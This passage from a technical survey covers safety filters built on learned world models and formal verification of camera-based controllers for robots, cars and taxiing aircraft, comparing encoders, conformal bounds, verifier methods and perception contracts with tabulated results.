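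They ran each filter in closed loop on three simulated tasks, using the same 50 starting states for every filter. A humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. A car, filmed from above, had to pass two obstacles. In CarGoal, a car with a forward-facing camera had to cross an arena with hazardous areas. The table gives the average number of time steps per episode that the machine spent in the failure set, followed by the share of episodes in which it reached its goal, including those with violations on the way. In all the filters shown, the encoder kept learning while the filter trained, which is called fine-tuning for the pre-trained models.

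| Encoder | Humanoid | Car with two obstacles | CarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 (36%) | 8.18 (98%) | 61.06 (100%) |
| DINO-CLS | 0.42 (44%) | 0.60 (98%) | 30.68 (26%) |
| DINO | 4.62 (36%) | 2.58 (98%) | 35.78 (26%) |
| VC-1 | 1.74 (0%) | 7.26 (98%) | 19.40 (24%) |
| R3M | 0.44 (50%) | 7.90 (98%) | 48.52 (32%) |
| ResNet-50 | 5.30 (32%) | 5.50 (98%) | 19.74 (20%) |
| Trained with the world model | 8.10 (42%) | 4.50 (98%) | 35.70 (6%) |
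| Trained with the filter | 2.82 (2%) | 5.96 (98%) | 36.04 (28%) |

DINO-CLS did best overall. It removed over 90% of the violations in the first two tasks without reducing the success rate. In CarGoal it only halved them, and the success rate fell from 100% to 26%. Violations can therefore fall partly because the machine no longer makes progress on its task, as with VC-1 on the humanoid.

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons with frozen encoders, but some filters did worse than no filter. The table has two examples in the humanoid column, and in CarGoal the frozen R3M encoder led to 73 violations per episode, compared with 61 without a filter. A conventional filter cannot make safety worse while its assumptions hold, but a learned filter may replace a safe action with an unsafe one.

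Testing only the failure classifier is much quicker than training a whole filter, but it was a poor guide to which encoder to choose. In CarGoal, the classifier's output correlated with the true distance to the hazards at 0.93 with fine-tuned DINO and 0.79 with VC-1, yet the VC-1 filter had only about half as many violations. Recognising a failure in one image is easier than estimating whether the machine can still avoid one.

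Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter should use the world model during operation or read the value of the proposed action directly from Q. The better choice depended on how accurately the world model predicted. On the humanoid, with frozen encoders, using the world model cut violations from 3.52 to 1.86 with DINO, whose predictions were accurate, but raised them from 1.88 to 8.14 with R3M, whose predictions were poor. Fine-tuning the encoders changes what the latent states represent, so the filter can't use the world model this way unless engineers retrain it.

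### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent state

An encoder discards most of the information in an image, so it can map two different situations to the same latent state. If an action is safe in one but leads to failure in the other, the filter will either allow it in both or block it in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Further training of the classifier or V cannot correct this. World models are prone to this problem because their encoders learn to make the next latent state predictable, and they can do this well while discarding information that matters for safety.

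If an encoder gives two situations similar latent states, but an action is safe in only one of them, a filter can still avoid nearly all failures by refusing the action in both. This makes the filter conservative. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how much conservatism an encoder forces on a filter in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They used recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent state and an action, and called a transition a hazard if the action led to a failure or left the fallback controller unable to prevent one. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells, because two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state. They then measured the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

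Suppose a log has 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20 + 10)/100 = 60%. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse all three to avoid accepting a hazard, which means also refusing 60 safe transitions. Refusing only these cells is enough, so 60% is the minimum. The same argument holds for any log and any division into cells. If a better encoder moved the single hazard in B to cell D, the overlap would fall to 30%.

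The overlap depends on cell size, because a single hazard affects the whole cell, however large it is. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it does not limit a filter whose classifier can label transitions in the same cell differently.

Mootz and colleagues used it to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushed a ball towards a goal, and a randomly placed block was visible only in the camera images. In the first design, the filter used the latent state of an ordinary world model. In the second, the world model also learned from the safety labels. The third kept the ordinary world model and gave the filter a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels.

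To compare the three filters fairly, the researchers used conformal prediction to give them all the same accepted risk. A classifier gave each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refused actions that scored at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers scored one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes. For a risk of 2%, 0.02 × (598 + 1) is just under 12, so they used the 11th smallest score. A new hazard then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, provided it is exchangeable with those 598 hazards.

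| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The separate encoder had less than half the overlap, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions. With this filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one, while the share of episodes that ended in a contact fell from 48% to 7%.

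The filter on the ordinary world model met the 2% target even though the model's latent state contained almost no information about the block. The researchers rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. This filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. Most hazards in the maze came from the walls, so failures with the block had little effect on the average. A conformal bound on all hazards together can therefore hide a high failure rate for one kind of hazard.

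The study covers one maze and one world model. The bound applies to the random actions in the recorded data, but a planner chooses its actions deliberately, so exchangeability may fail in use.

A separate encoder can recover information that the world model drops, but it can't recover information that the camera never recorded. A full mug and an empty one can look the same from the side, in which case every encoder gives them the same latent state. According to Mootz and colleagues, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy showed in 2025 that latent safety filters fail when the latent state lacks the information that safety depends on. Information missing from the current image can come only from another sensor or a memory of earlier images.

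### When the world model predicts wrongly

A world model may predict badly even when its latent state contains everything relevant, for example on a floor more slippery than any in its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy addressed this in 2025 with UNISafe, a filter that uses several trained prediction networks and treats a latent state as a failure when their predictions differ too much. The filter avoids unfamiliar situations as well as dangerous ones.

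In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found that the networks can agree and all be wrong. They simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as in training once it entered a slippery zone. The disagreement between UNISafe's networks hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. At each step, their own filter measures the world model's error directly by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and evaluates the proposed action by the lowest value of V in that ball.

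Adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction for changing conditions, sets the radius. It adjusts the accepted risk α_t after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where α is the target, λ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if not. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. An error outside the ball lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the next ball larger, and an error inside raises it by 0.01. These adjustments balance if one error in five falls outside. This works without exchangeability, since the rule reacts to whatever errors occur. But to stop the filter from considering latent states that make no physical sense, they also capped the radius, using calibration runs that do have to be exchangeable with the new one.

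Their theorem limits how often errors exceed the capped radius. With the settings used for their simulated arm, there is a 95% probability that errors exceed it in at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. This limit falls towards 30% in longer runs. The bound is loose and covers prediction errors rather than collisions. Cao and Bansal state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

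The researchers tested four filters on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying 20 failing and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, the new filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while a filter built on the original recipe prevented few. When the images arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. In a simulated task of placing a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often stalled because it classified so many latent states as unfamiliar. The new filter completed the task most often. Its extra computation raised the time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for 15 decisions a second.

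### Planning with calibrated errors

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a guarantee by calibrating the world model's prediction errors before deployment and planning around them. Its system, SLS², is a planner that chooses the robot's actions itself, rather than a filter for other controllers. A network estimates the shape of the prediction error for each latent state and action, and conformal prediction sets its size. For a total risk δ over T steps, each step gets δ/T. The planner then computes a tube around the planned path that contains every latent state the robot could reach if each error stays within its calibrated set. The whole tube must avoid the states that a failure classifier marks as unsafe and stay in the region of latent space that the calibration data cover.

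The paper proves that the latent state stays inside the tube throughout the plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that errors in operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and that the planned error sets are large enough for the states the robot visits. It also relies on a linear approximation of the dynamics around the path. Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to meet, because the calibration runs are randomised while the planner picks actions for a purpose. Conformal prediction calibrates the failure classifier separately, but the classifier can still be wrong, and that risk adds to the risk of leaving the tube.

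The table shows the share of simulated runs that respected the constraint in three tasks, with about 35 runs for each method.

| | Keep a joint within set angles | Keep a cube below 9 cm | Move a rope around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Same planner with a latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Planner with constraints but no tube | 100% | 31% | 69% |
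| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The latent safety filter, which followed the original method, was perfect in one task and useless in another, and in the rope task it did worse than no filter. Most of the difference in the cube task came from the tube. The tube added little computing time, with each decision taking 0.36 to 0.65 seconds with it and 0.35 to 0.60 seconds without it. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two real robot arms, but only using the version of the planner without constraints, so all the safety results come from simulation.

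### Tests on a walking robot

A filter that works in simulation may fail on a real machine because real images look different from simulated ones. Li (2026), in the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, measured this effect on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The filter corrects the commanded walking speed and turning rate, and a separate controller moves the joints. Li trained versions with a camera, with LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) and with both, then tested each on the real robot in ten set-ups with a bin in its path. Li repeated the tests after fine-tuning the filters on 157 remote-controlled runs of the real robot.

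| Sensor | Collisions in simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The camera filter's performance dropped the most when it was moved to the real robot, and even after fine-tuning it let the robot hit the bin in half of the runs. Checking actions with a world model reduced this to four in ten. LiDAR measures distance directly, whereas the camera filter must estimate it from how the scene looks.

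Even the best filter did not keep the robot out of the failure set. In training, Li defined failure as coming within 1 m of an obstacle, but with both sensors and fine-tuning, the robot's closest approach to the centre of the bin averaged 0.68 m. The filter prevented most collisions only because the failure set included a wide margin around the bin.

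## How can safety be proved when the controller's input is a camera image?

Engineers can prove a vision-based system safe if they replace the camera with a model, a function that produces images from states. Connecting this model to the controller gives a single network whose inputs are a few physical quantities. Established tools can then compute which states the closed loop can reach. The proof covers every image the model can produce, but no others.

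### What a neural network verifier decides

A neural network verifier decides whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output, where linear inequalities describe both the inputs and the forbidden outputs. Engineers can also use it to find the smallest and largest output for a set of inputs. If a controller receives position and heading, for example, they can find the range of steering angles it might choose when the vehicle is between 4.1 and 4.3 m from the centreline.

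Many verifiers pass bounds through the network layer by layer. A typical network alternates weighted sums with ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), which always equals 1. If the verifier keeps only a range for each term, it gets 0 to 1 for both, so its range for the sum is 0 to 2. If it keeps each term as a linear function of x, the sum is exactly 1. Linear bounds take longer to compute, and they are inexact when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. When the bounds are too loose to show whether the network is safe, the verifier can split the input set and check each piece separately.

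Nobody has such inequalities for the set of all runway images, so most verification work on images considers slight changes to each pixel of a single picture. Katz and colleagues point out that this covers noise but misses changes in lighting or skid marks. Widening each pixel's limits to include every runway picture does not help, because most pixels are bright in some pictures and dark in others. The set would then contain almost every possible image, and the network could produce almost any output on it.

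### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera in the TaxiNet example with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator takes four inputs: the position p, the heading error θ and two latent variables. The latent variables are random numbers that represent whatever makes two images from the same state differ, which here is mainly the view of the painted dashes. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that turns four numbers into a steering angle. Verifiers at the time needed simple networks, so the researchers first trained a convolutional generator and then a smaller ReLU network to imitate it.

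They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells, each 17 cm by 0.47°. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted values of the latent variables. The dynamics turn this into a range of next states, and every cell that the range touches counts as a successor.

Suppose a cell covers positions from 4.13 to 4.30 m and headings from 0 to 0.47°, and the verifier finds steering angles between −3.5° and −2.5°. One second later, the heading lies between −3.5° and −2.0° and the position between 3.97 and 4.23 m. These ranges overlap four rows and two columns of cells, so the cell has eight successors.

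Once every cell has a list of successors, the safety question becomes a search through a finite graph. The search marks all cells more than 10 m from the centreline, then repeatedly marks any cell with a marked successor until nothing changes. From an unmarked cell, the aircraft can never leave the runway. A marked cell may or may not be safe, because the successor lists are overapproximations. Following the successors forward from a set of starting cells shows where the aircraft can end up. If the set of cells stops changing, the aircraft stays inside it for ever.

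Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The cells of the state space that the proof left undecided were near the runway's edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. From every starting position on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline.

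The researchers also measured how well the generator covers real images by using the verifier to find the closest image it can produce to each training image. Recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. Using this measure, they detected a faulty generator that produced only views between the dashes. But they calculated recall on the training images, so it does not test other conditions. The controller can also output different steering angles for two images with similar pixel values.

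### Why the computed set grows too large

Cai and colleagues identified two sources of overapproximation in this method. One-step error arises within a single control period. The calculation above combines the largest heading in the cell with the largest steering angle, but the steering rule gives a smaller angle when the estimated heading is larger, so the two extremes may never occur together. Multi-step error comes from rounding up to whole cells. In the example, the eight successor cells cover about 70% more area than the computed range, and each of them has successors of its own.

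Cai and colleagues used composition to reduce one-step error. Composition adds the dynamics to the joined network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly and can account for how the steering depends on the current state. They used unrolling to reduce multi-step error. Unrolling chains several copies of the loop into one larger network, so rounding happens only once every few steps.

The simplest form of composition failed for taxiing because the verifier's first rough bounds on the steering angle extended beyond 90°, which made the bounds on the tangent in the dynamics infinite. The researchers switched to an exact verifier, which records which inputs produce each set of outputs, and approximated the dynamics by a linear function with a bounded error.

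From a single starting cell, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps, composition gave 40, and composition with two-step unrolling gave 25. When the aircraft could start anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the final sets had 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively. Unrolling two steps instead of one raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955, but the added precision can determine whether a proof succeeds. On a coarser grid, with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

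### Why slower control was easier to verify

Cai and colleagues' second test was an emergency braking system, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and a network sets the brakes from images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. They ran 5,000 simulations from each cell to find the cells from which the car can crash, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe. They repeated this for three control rates.

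| Control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved with 1 step | Proved with 2 steps | Proved with 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 20 Hz, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and this car moves at most 1.5 cm in each 0.05-second step. But if it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it enters the next cell, and the method rounds up and counts that whole cell as reachable. This repeats at every step, so after 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the real car has moved at most 1.5 m.

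Rounding can also cancel the effect of braking. Each speed cell spans 0.3 m/s, but braking at 4 m/s² slows the car by only 0.2 m/s in a 0.05-second step. A car at the top of its cell is therefore still in that cell after one step, and after rounding it may be at the top again, so in the computed set it may never slow down. With a 0.1-second step, the car slows by 0.4 m/s, so it must leave the cell.

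The time between roundings therefore matters more than the number of steps. Two steps at 20 Hz and one step at 10 Hz both give 0.1 seconds between roundings, and the number of cells proved safe was almost the same, 384 and 390. For 0.2 seconds, the numbers were 2,892 and 2,859. Slower control made the car slightly less safe in simulation but made the proof much easier. Unrolling more than three steps was impractical because the combined network became too large.

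A controller with attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, gave almost the same result at 10 Hz, with 5,707 cells proved safe. But the three-step analysis took 3,609 hours of computing, compared with 374 for the convolutional controller. Both systems have only two state variables, and Cai and colleagues warn that computing time could grow exponentially with the number of variables.

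ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues dealt with the extreme case, a taxiing controller that adjusts the steering continuously. For each cell, they fitted a linear function to the joined generator and controller and added enough uncertainty to cover its largest error. A standard tool for differential equations then computed the motion. The fit has to hold everywhere the aircraft may go during a time step, so if the computed motion left the region of the fit, the method enlarged the region and tried again. Verifiers still had to check each fit, and some of these checks were difficult for the leading tools.

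### Cameras described by geometry

In simple scenes, engineers can derive the camera's images from optics instead of using a learned camera model. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, argued for this because researchers had tested learned models only on samples. In their landing example, the image is black and white, measures 16 by 16 pixels, and shows only the two long edges of a runway as lines. A pixel is on if a line crosses one of its sides.

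Perspective involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. The researchers therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. In these coordinates, a ReLU network can test whether a line crosses a pixel. The network can then model the camera with weights calculated from geometry instead of learned, so it has no training error.

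This network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. That is about 17,400 per line for the 16 × 16 image, and it would be 2.7 million per line for a 200 × 200 image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 regions, and checking the controller took an average of 76 seconds per region. Their model contains only the two lines and has no image noise.

In 2023, Habeeb and colleagues divided the camera positions in three-dimensional scenes into image-invariant regions. The camera produces exactly the same image from every position in a region, so the controller's action is also the same, and running the network once is enough to find it. But a new region begins whenever the edge of an object moves into another pixel, so higher resolution and more detailed scenes both increase the number of regions.

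### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Gaussian splatting, which some safety filters use for their maps, can also serve as a camera model. It reproduces real scenes from photographs but still renders each image by a known formula. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) used it to compute lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colour over a range of camera positions and angles, and proved that every image rendered from within that range lies between the bounds.

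Rendering projects each ellipsoid onto the image, calculates how opaque it is at each pixel and blends the colours from front to back. If the camera position is uncertain, the order of the ellipsoids may be uncertain too. A simple bound would allow several ellipsoids to be in front at once and count all their colours in full, which could turn the pixel white. Li and colleagues compared every pair of ellipsoids instead of sorting them by depth, which renders the same image but gives tighter bounds.

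The method handled scenes with more than 750,000 ellipsoids and images of up to 200 by 200 pixels. It took 20 minutes on one view of an airport at 160 by 160 pixels. The average gap between the two bounds was 0.64, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1.73. In images from random camera positions within the same range, the average gap was 0.07. Much of the computed variation therefore probably never occurs, although random samples can miss extreme cases. Splitting the range of camera positions into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes more time.

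Li and colleagues also varied the scene itself, for example by moving trees by up to a metre or changing their colour. Their method can therefore describe some changes in the surroundings in physical terms, which the latent variables of a learned generator do not allow. However, it only bounds the image. They leave it to future work to pass these bounds through a controller and its dynamics, where loose colour bounds would lead to loose bounds on the actions.

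### One image for each state

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that latent variables make verification needlessly hard. These variables have no physical meaning, so engineers have to choose wide limits for them, and the generator produces a far larger set of images than the camera would. The paper's generator, called a world model, computes one image from the state alone.

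The image generator does not need to reproduce every pixel well. The researchers covered patches of each training image to see which ones affected the controller's action, then gave those patches more weight in training. They also penalised any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images.

They tested this generator on four simulated tasks with greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, which have 72 times as many pixels as TaxiNet's images. The error in the controller's actions was 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than with a generator that had two latent variables, and the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

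Even so, the vision networks caused 67% to 78% of the remaining overapproximation on average. Their share was larger for large starting cells, because a wider range of states produces a wider range of images. Geng and colleagues therefore split such cells along the state variable that most affects the controller's actions. To find it, they halve the cell along each variable in turn, simulate the system from the centre of each half and compare the actions.

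One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The safety condition concerns the pole's angle and hardly depends on the cart's speed, but the speed changes where the cart appears in later images. After 800 seconds of computing, the new rule left 8% of the starting states undecided, compared with 22% when the method halved every variable. In a braking task with four variables, 56% remained undecided. The proofs cover only 20 time steps, whereas the taxiing proofs cover unlimited time.

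Removing the latent variables also removes variation in the surroundings from the model. A proof with this generator covers only one image for each state, so it doesn't apply when the same position is seen in different light. Geng and colleagues expect that cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting may be difficult for their generator.

### Training with the verifier in the loop

A network that drives well may still be hard to verify, because its outputs vary too much over small sets of inputs. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore used the verifier during training. They started with a controller that imitates a conventional one, then trained it further to reduce the sum of two terms. The first is the difference from the original controller's actions, which preserves good driving. The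 second grows with the verifier's bounds on how far the vehicle can stray from the centre of its lane over K steps. They trained most often on the starting states with the worst bounds and gradually increased K.

The guarantee is semi-probabilistic: it holds for all images from the generator, but only for a proportion of the starting states. The researchers draw N starting states at random and verify each one for all values of the generator's ten latent variables. If V of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new start from the same distribution is safe for K steps is at least

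V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. For 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.03, so if 1,900 of those states pass, at least about 92% of new starts are safe. Checking sampled states is easier than verifying a whole region, because each reachable set starts from a single point.

They tested the method on simulated taxiing, simulated lane following and a 1:10 scale car in a model town. Its controllers had a considerably higher certified probability than those trained with three other methods for safe control, and they drove about as well. For the model town, they used 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt a generator trained on simulator images. The images had only 8 by 16 pixels.

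### A proof about the model of the images

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to the image model, not to the real camera. This objection is less serious when the model includes more variation.

| System | Image size | What can vary besides the state |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, learned generator | 8 × 16 | Two latent variables |
| Emergency braking | 32 × 32 | Four latent variables, each within ±0.01 |
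| Landing, geometric camera | 16 × 16 | Nothing |
| Four tasks, one image per state | 96 × 96 | Nothing |
| Lane following, verifier in training | 8 × 16 | Ten latent variables |

The braking example limits all four latent variables to a very narrow range, ±0.01. In training, these variables came from a standard normal distribution, where all four fall within that range in only about four of every billion samples. The proof therefore covers hardly more than one image per state.

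In the taxiing example, the generator learned from images of one stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Fremont and colleagues varied those conditions and found that Boeing's original system often failed. Their result does not contradict the proof, which covers a different network and a much smaller set of images. The proof also excludes the kind of pixel noise that Julian and colleagues used to steer their simulated aircraft off the runway.

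Cai and colleagues accept that a controller shown to be safe with a generator's images may not be safe in the real world. They argue that the method still improves on testing because it examines whole sets of states and images at once, while a simulation examines a single run. This is a fair argument for using the method to find weaknesses in a controller, but it gives no reason to believe that the generator can produce all the images a real camera would capture.

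Ma and colleagues explicitly assume the missing condition, that for every state and environment the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. If the verifier also allows every generated image to change by up to ε, the proof also holds for the real system. Because the assumption covers all environments, no set of test images can prove it, though one could disprove it. The paper reports no measured value of ε, and a larger ε makes the bounds looser.

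Another option is to compare how the system behaves with real and generated images. Geng and colleagues did this from 20 starting states per task. The average difference between the resulting paths was less than 1% of the range of the state variables in three tasks, and 4.5% in the braking task. A statistical bound on this difference could extend the proofs to the real system, but they have not yet derived one. Perception contracts leave the images out of the proof altogether and instead state how large the perception error may be.

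### Verification compared with filtering

Verification accepts or rejects a fixed controller without changing its actions. An accepted controller runs without any additional component, and it doesn't need the estimate of the true state that a conventional safety filter needs during operation. If the proof fails, the controller is no safer than before, and engineers may not know whether the danger is real or the bounds are too loose. They can retrain the network, restrict the starting states or spend more computing time on a finer analysis. Every change to the network requires a new proof, whereas a filter keeps its guarantee when the controller changes. For the convolutional braking controller, a new proof takes up to 374 hours of computing.

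## Can a proof leave the images out and rely on bounds on perception error?

A proof can leave the images out if it assumes a limit on the perception error. The control rule receives only the estimated state, so the image affects the motion only through that estimate. If engineers know how far an estimate can be from the true state, they can prove the closed loop safe with older methods that don't involve neural networks. They need no surrogate image model, and the network can be any size because they don't have to analyse its layers. But someone still has to show by testing that the network's error stays within the assumed limit.

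### One part to prove, one part to test

This is an assume-guarantee argument, which proves one part of a system safe under an assumption about another part and checks that assumption separately. In vision-based control, the assumption is a perception contract, a relation M that gives, for each true state s, the set M(s) of estimates the network may produce. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) define it by two conditions. Conformance means that the network's estimate lies in M(s) for every state and environmental condition under consideration. Correctness means that the control loop stays safe even if the controller receives the worst possible estimate from M(s) at every step. If both hold, the real system is safe, because the correctness proof covers every estimate the network can produce.

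Suppose the taxiing aircraft's position estimate is never more than 2 m wrong and its heading estimate is exact. The steering rule and the equations of motion then imply that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing along it stays within about 2 m of it, whatever order the errors come in. To meet Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, the errors would have to stay below about 1.5 m, so the calculation also gives engineers a target for the network. This target is cautious because the contract limits only the size of the errors, not their order, and errors that alternate from side to side largely cancel out.

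The proof establishes only correctness. Mitra and colleagues point out that a neural network verifier cannot check conformance, because the contract compares the estimate with the true state, which is not an input to the network. Engineers can measure conformance on labelled images, which are easy to get from a simulator and more expensive to get from a real vehicle with extra sensors.

The contract has to hold only in states that the system can reach, and the proof is supposed to find those states. Li and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because the proof can start from a very rough overapproximation of the reachable states and then establish much tighter limits.

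### Fitting a contract to data

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built contracts for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane. The car's network, LaneNet, finds lane markings in colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, far larger than the images in most proofs that use a surrogate image model. The team divided the states into regions and fitted a contract in each. They used linear regression on pairs of true and estimated values to find the centre of M(s), the network's typical estimate in state s. This centre can differ from the true value, so the contract accounts for consistent bias.

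The method derives the radius around this centre from the safety requirement rather than from the data. An optimiser searches for the estimate nearest the centre that would make the controller violate the requirement, and the method sets the radius just below that distance. The contract is therefore safe by construction, and the data show only how often the network's estimates satisfy it. A software verification tool then confirmed the result on C code for the controller and the dynamics.

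The share of the network's estimates that fell inside the contract depended on the region and the conditions. It could exceed 90% with smaller regions, less varied surroundings and a different safety requirement. Elsewhere the match was poor, which Hsieh and colleagues attribute to the proof's strict requirement that the car's tracking error must not grow from one step to the next. A car in the exact middle of its lane has no tracking error, so any wrong turn of the wheel violates this requirement, even though the car is far from the edge. They also warn against reading the share as a probability that the car is safe, because nobody knows how the sampled states and conditions relate to those on a real road.

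According to Mitra and colleagues, later work by Astorga and colleagues (2023) follows the same principle, choosing the contract that best fits the data among those that guarantee safety.

A proof that fails with a single error bound can succeed with a contract whose bound varies with the state. Suppose a braking car's estimate of the distance to an obstacle can be wrong by up to 10%. At 60 m this is 6 m, so a uniform bound has to allow an error of 6 m everywhere. At a true distance of 3 m, the estimate could then be 9 m and the controller might drive on into the obstacle, so the proof fails. A contract that allows an error of 10% of the distance permits only 0.3 m there. Mitra and colleagues report that uniform bounds work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive as they vary more.

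### Finding safe light for a landing

Li and colleagues instead asked under which conditions a given system is safe. In their simulated landing system, an aircraft approaches the runway from 2.3 km away along a 3° slope. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The simulation varies the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun to the runway from about −6° to 34°.

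The method fits the contract to data and then tests whether the contract is correct. Regression gives the centre, and quantile regression gives a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates in each state. A reachability tool computes where the aircraft can go under this contract. If the reachable set extends beyond the boxes, the method splits the set of starting states, drops the lighting conditions with the worst estimates (but never the normal conditions) and fits a new contract. The search ends with either a proof for the remaining conditions or a set of starting states and conditions that lead to failure. Li and colleagues prove that the search ends, provided the contracts tighten around the network's actual output as the conditions narrow.

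The number of samples follows from a standard inequality. To know the true conformance to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, one needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 34,500, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. They aimed for a conformance of 90% and measured 92.4%. (Strictly, the inequality calls for fresh samples, while their algorithm fits the contract to the same ones. With so many samples and such simple functions, the difference is probably small.)

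After 12 rounds, the method had removed many of the conditions with a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a set of conditions with nearly normal brightness and the sun at 14° to 23°, because glare hid the key points. The landing was safe at the same sun angles when the ambient light was dim, because the sun made up for the missing light. The aircraft left the boxes in eight of ten simulations under the removed conditions and in none of 30 under the remaining ones.

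The theorem covers only landings in which every estimate obeys the contract. In these 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of some 30,000 estimates obeyed it, which leaves an average of about 14 violations per landing. Brief violations did little harm, and only one landing left the computed reachable set. But this evidence comes only from simulations, and 30 safe landings out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

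The same method found safe levels of fog and light for a simulated racing drone with 12 state variables. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues lowered the target conformance to 70%. All 20 test flights in the safe conditions succeeded, while 19 of 20 outside them failed. This sharp boundary is useful, but the contract cannot keep the drone safe if the network may violate it on 30% of images.

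### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

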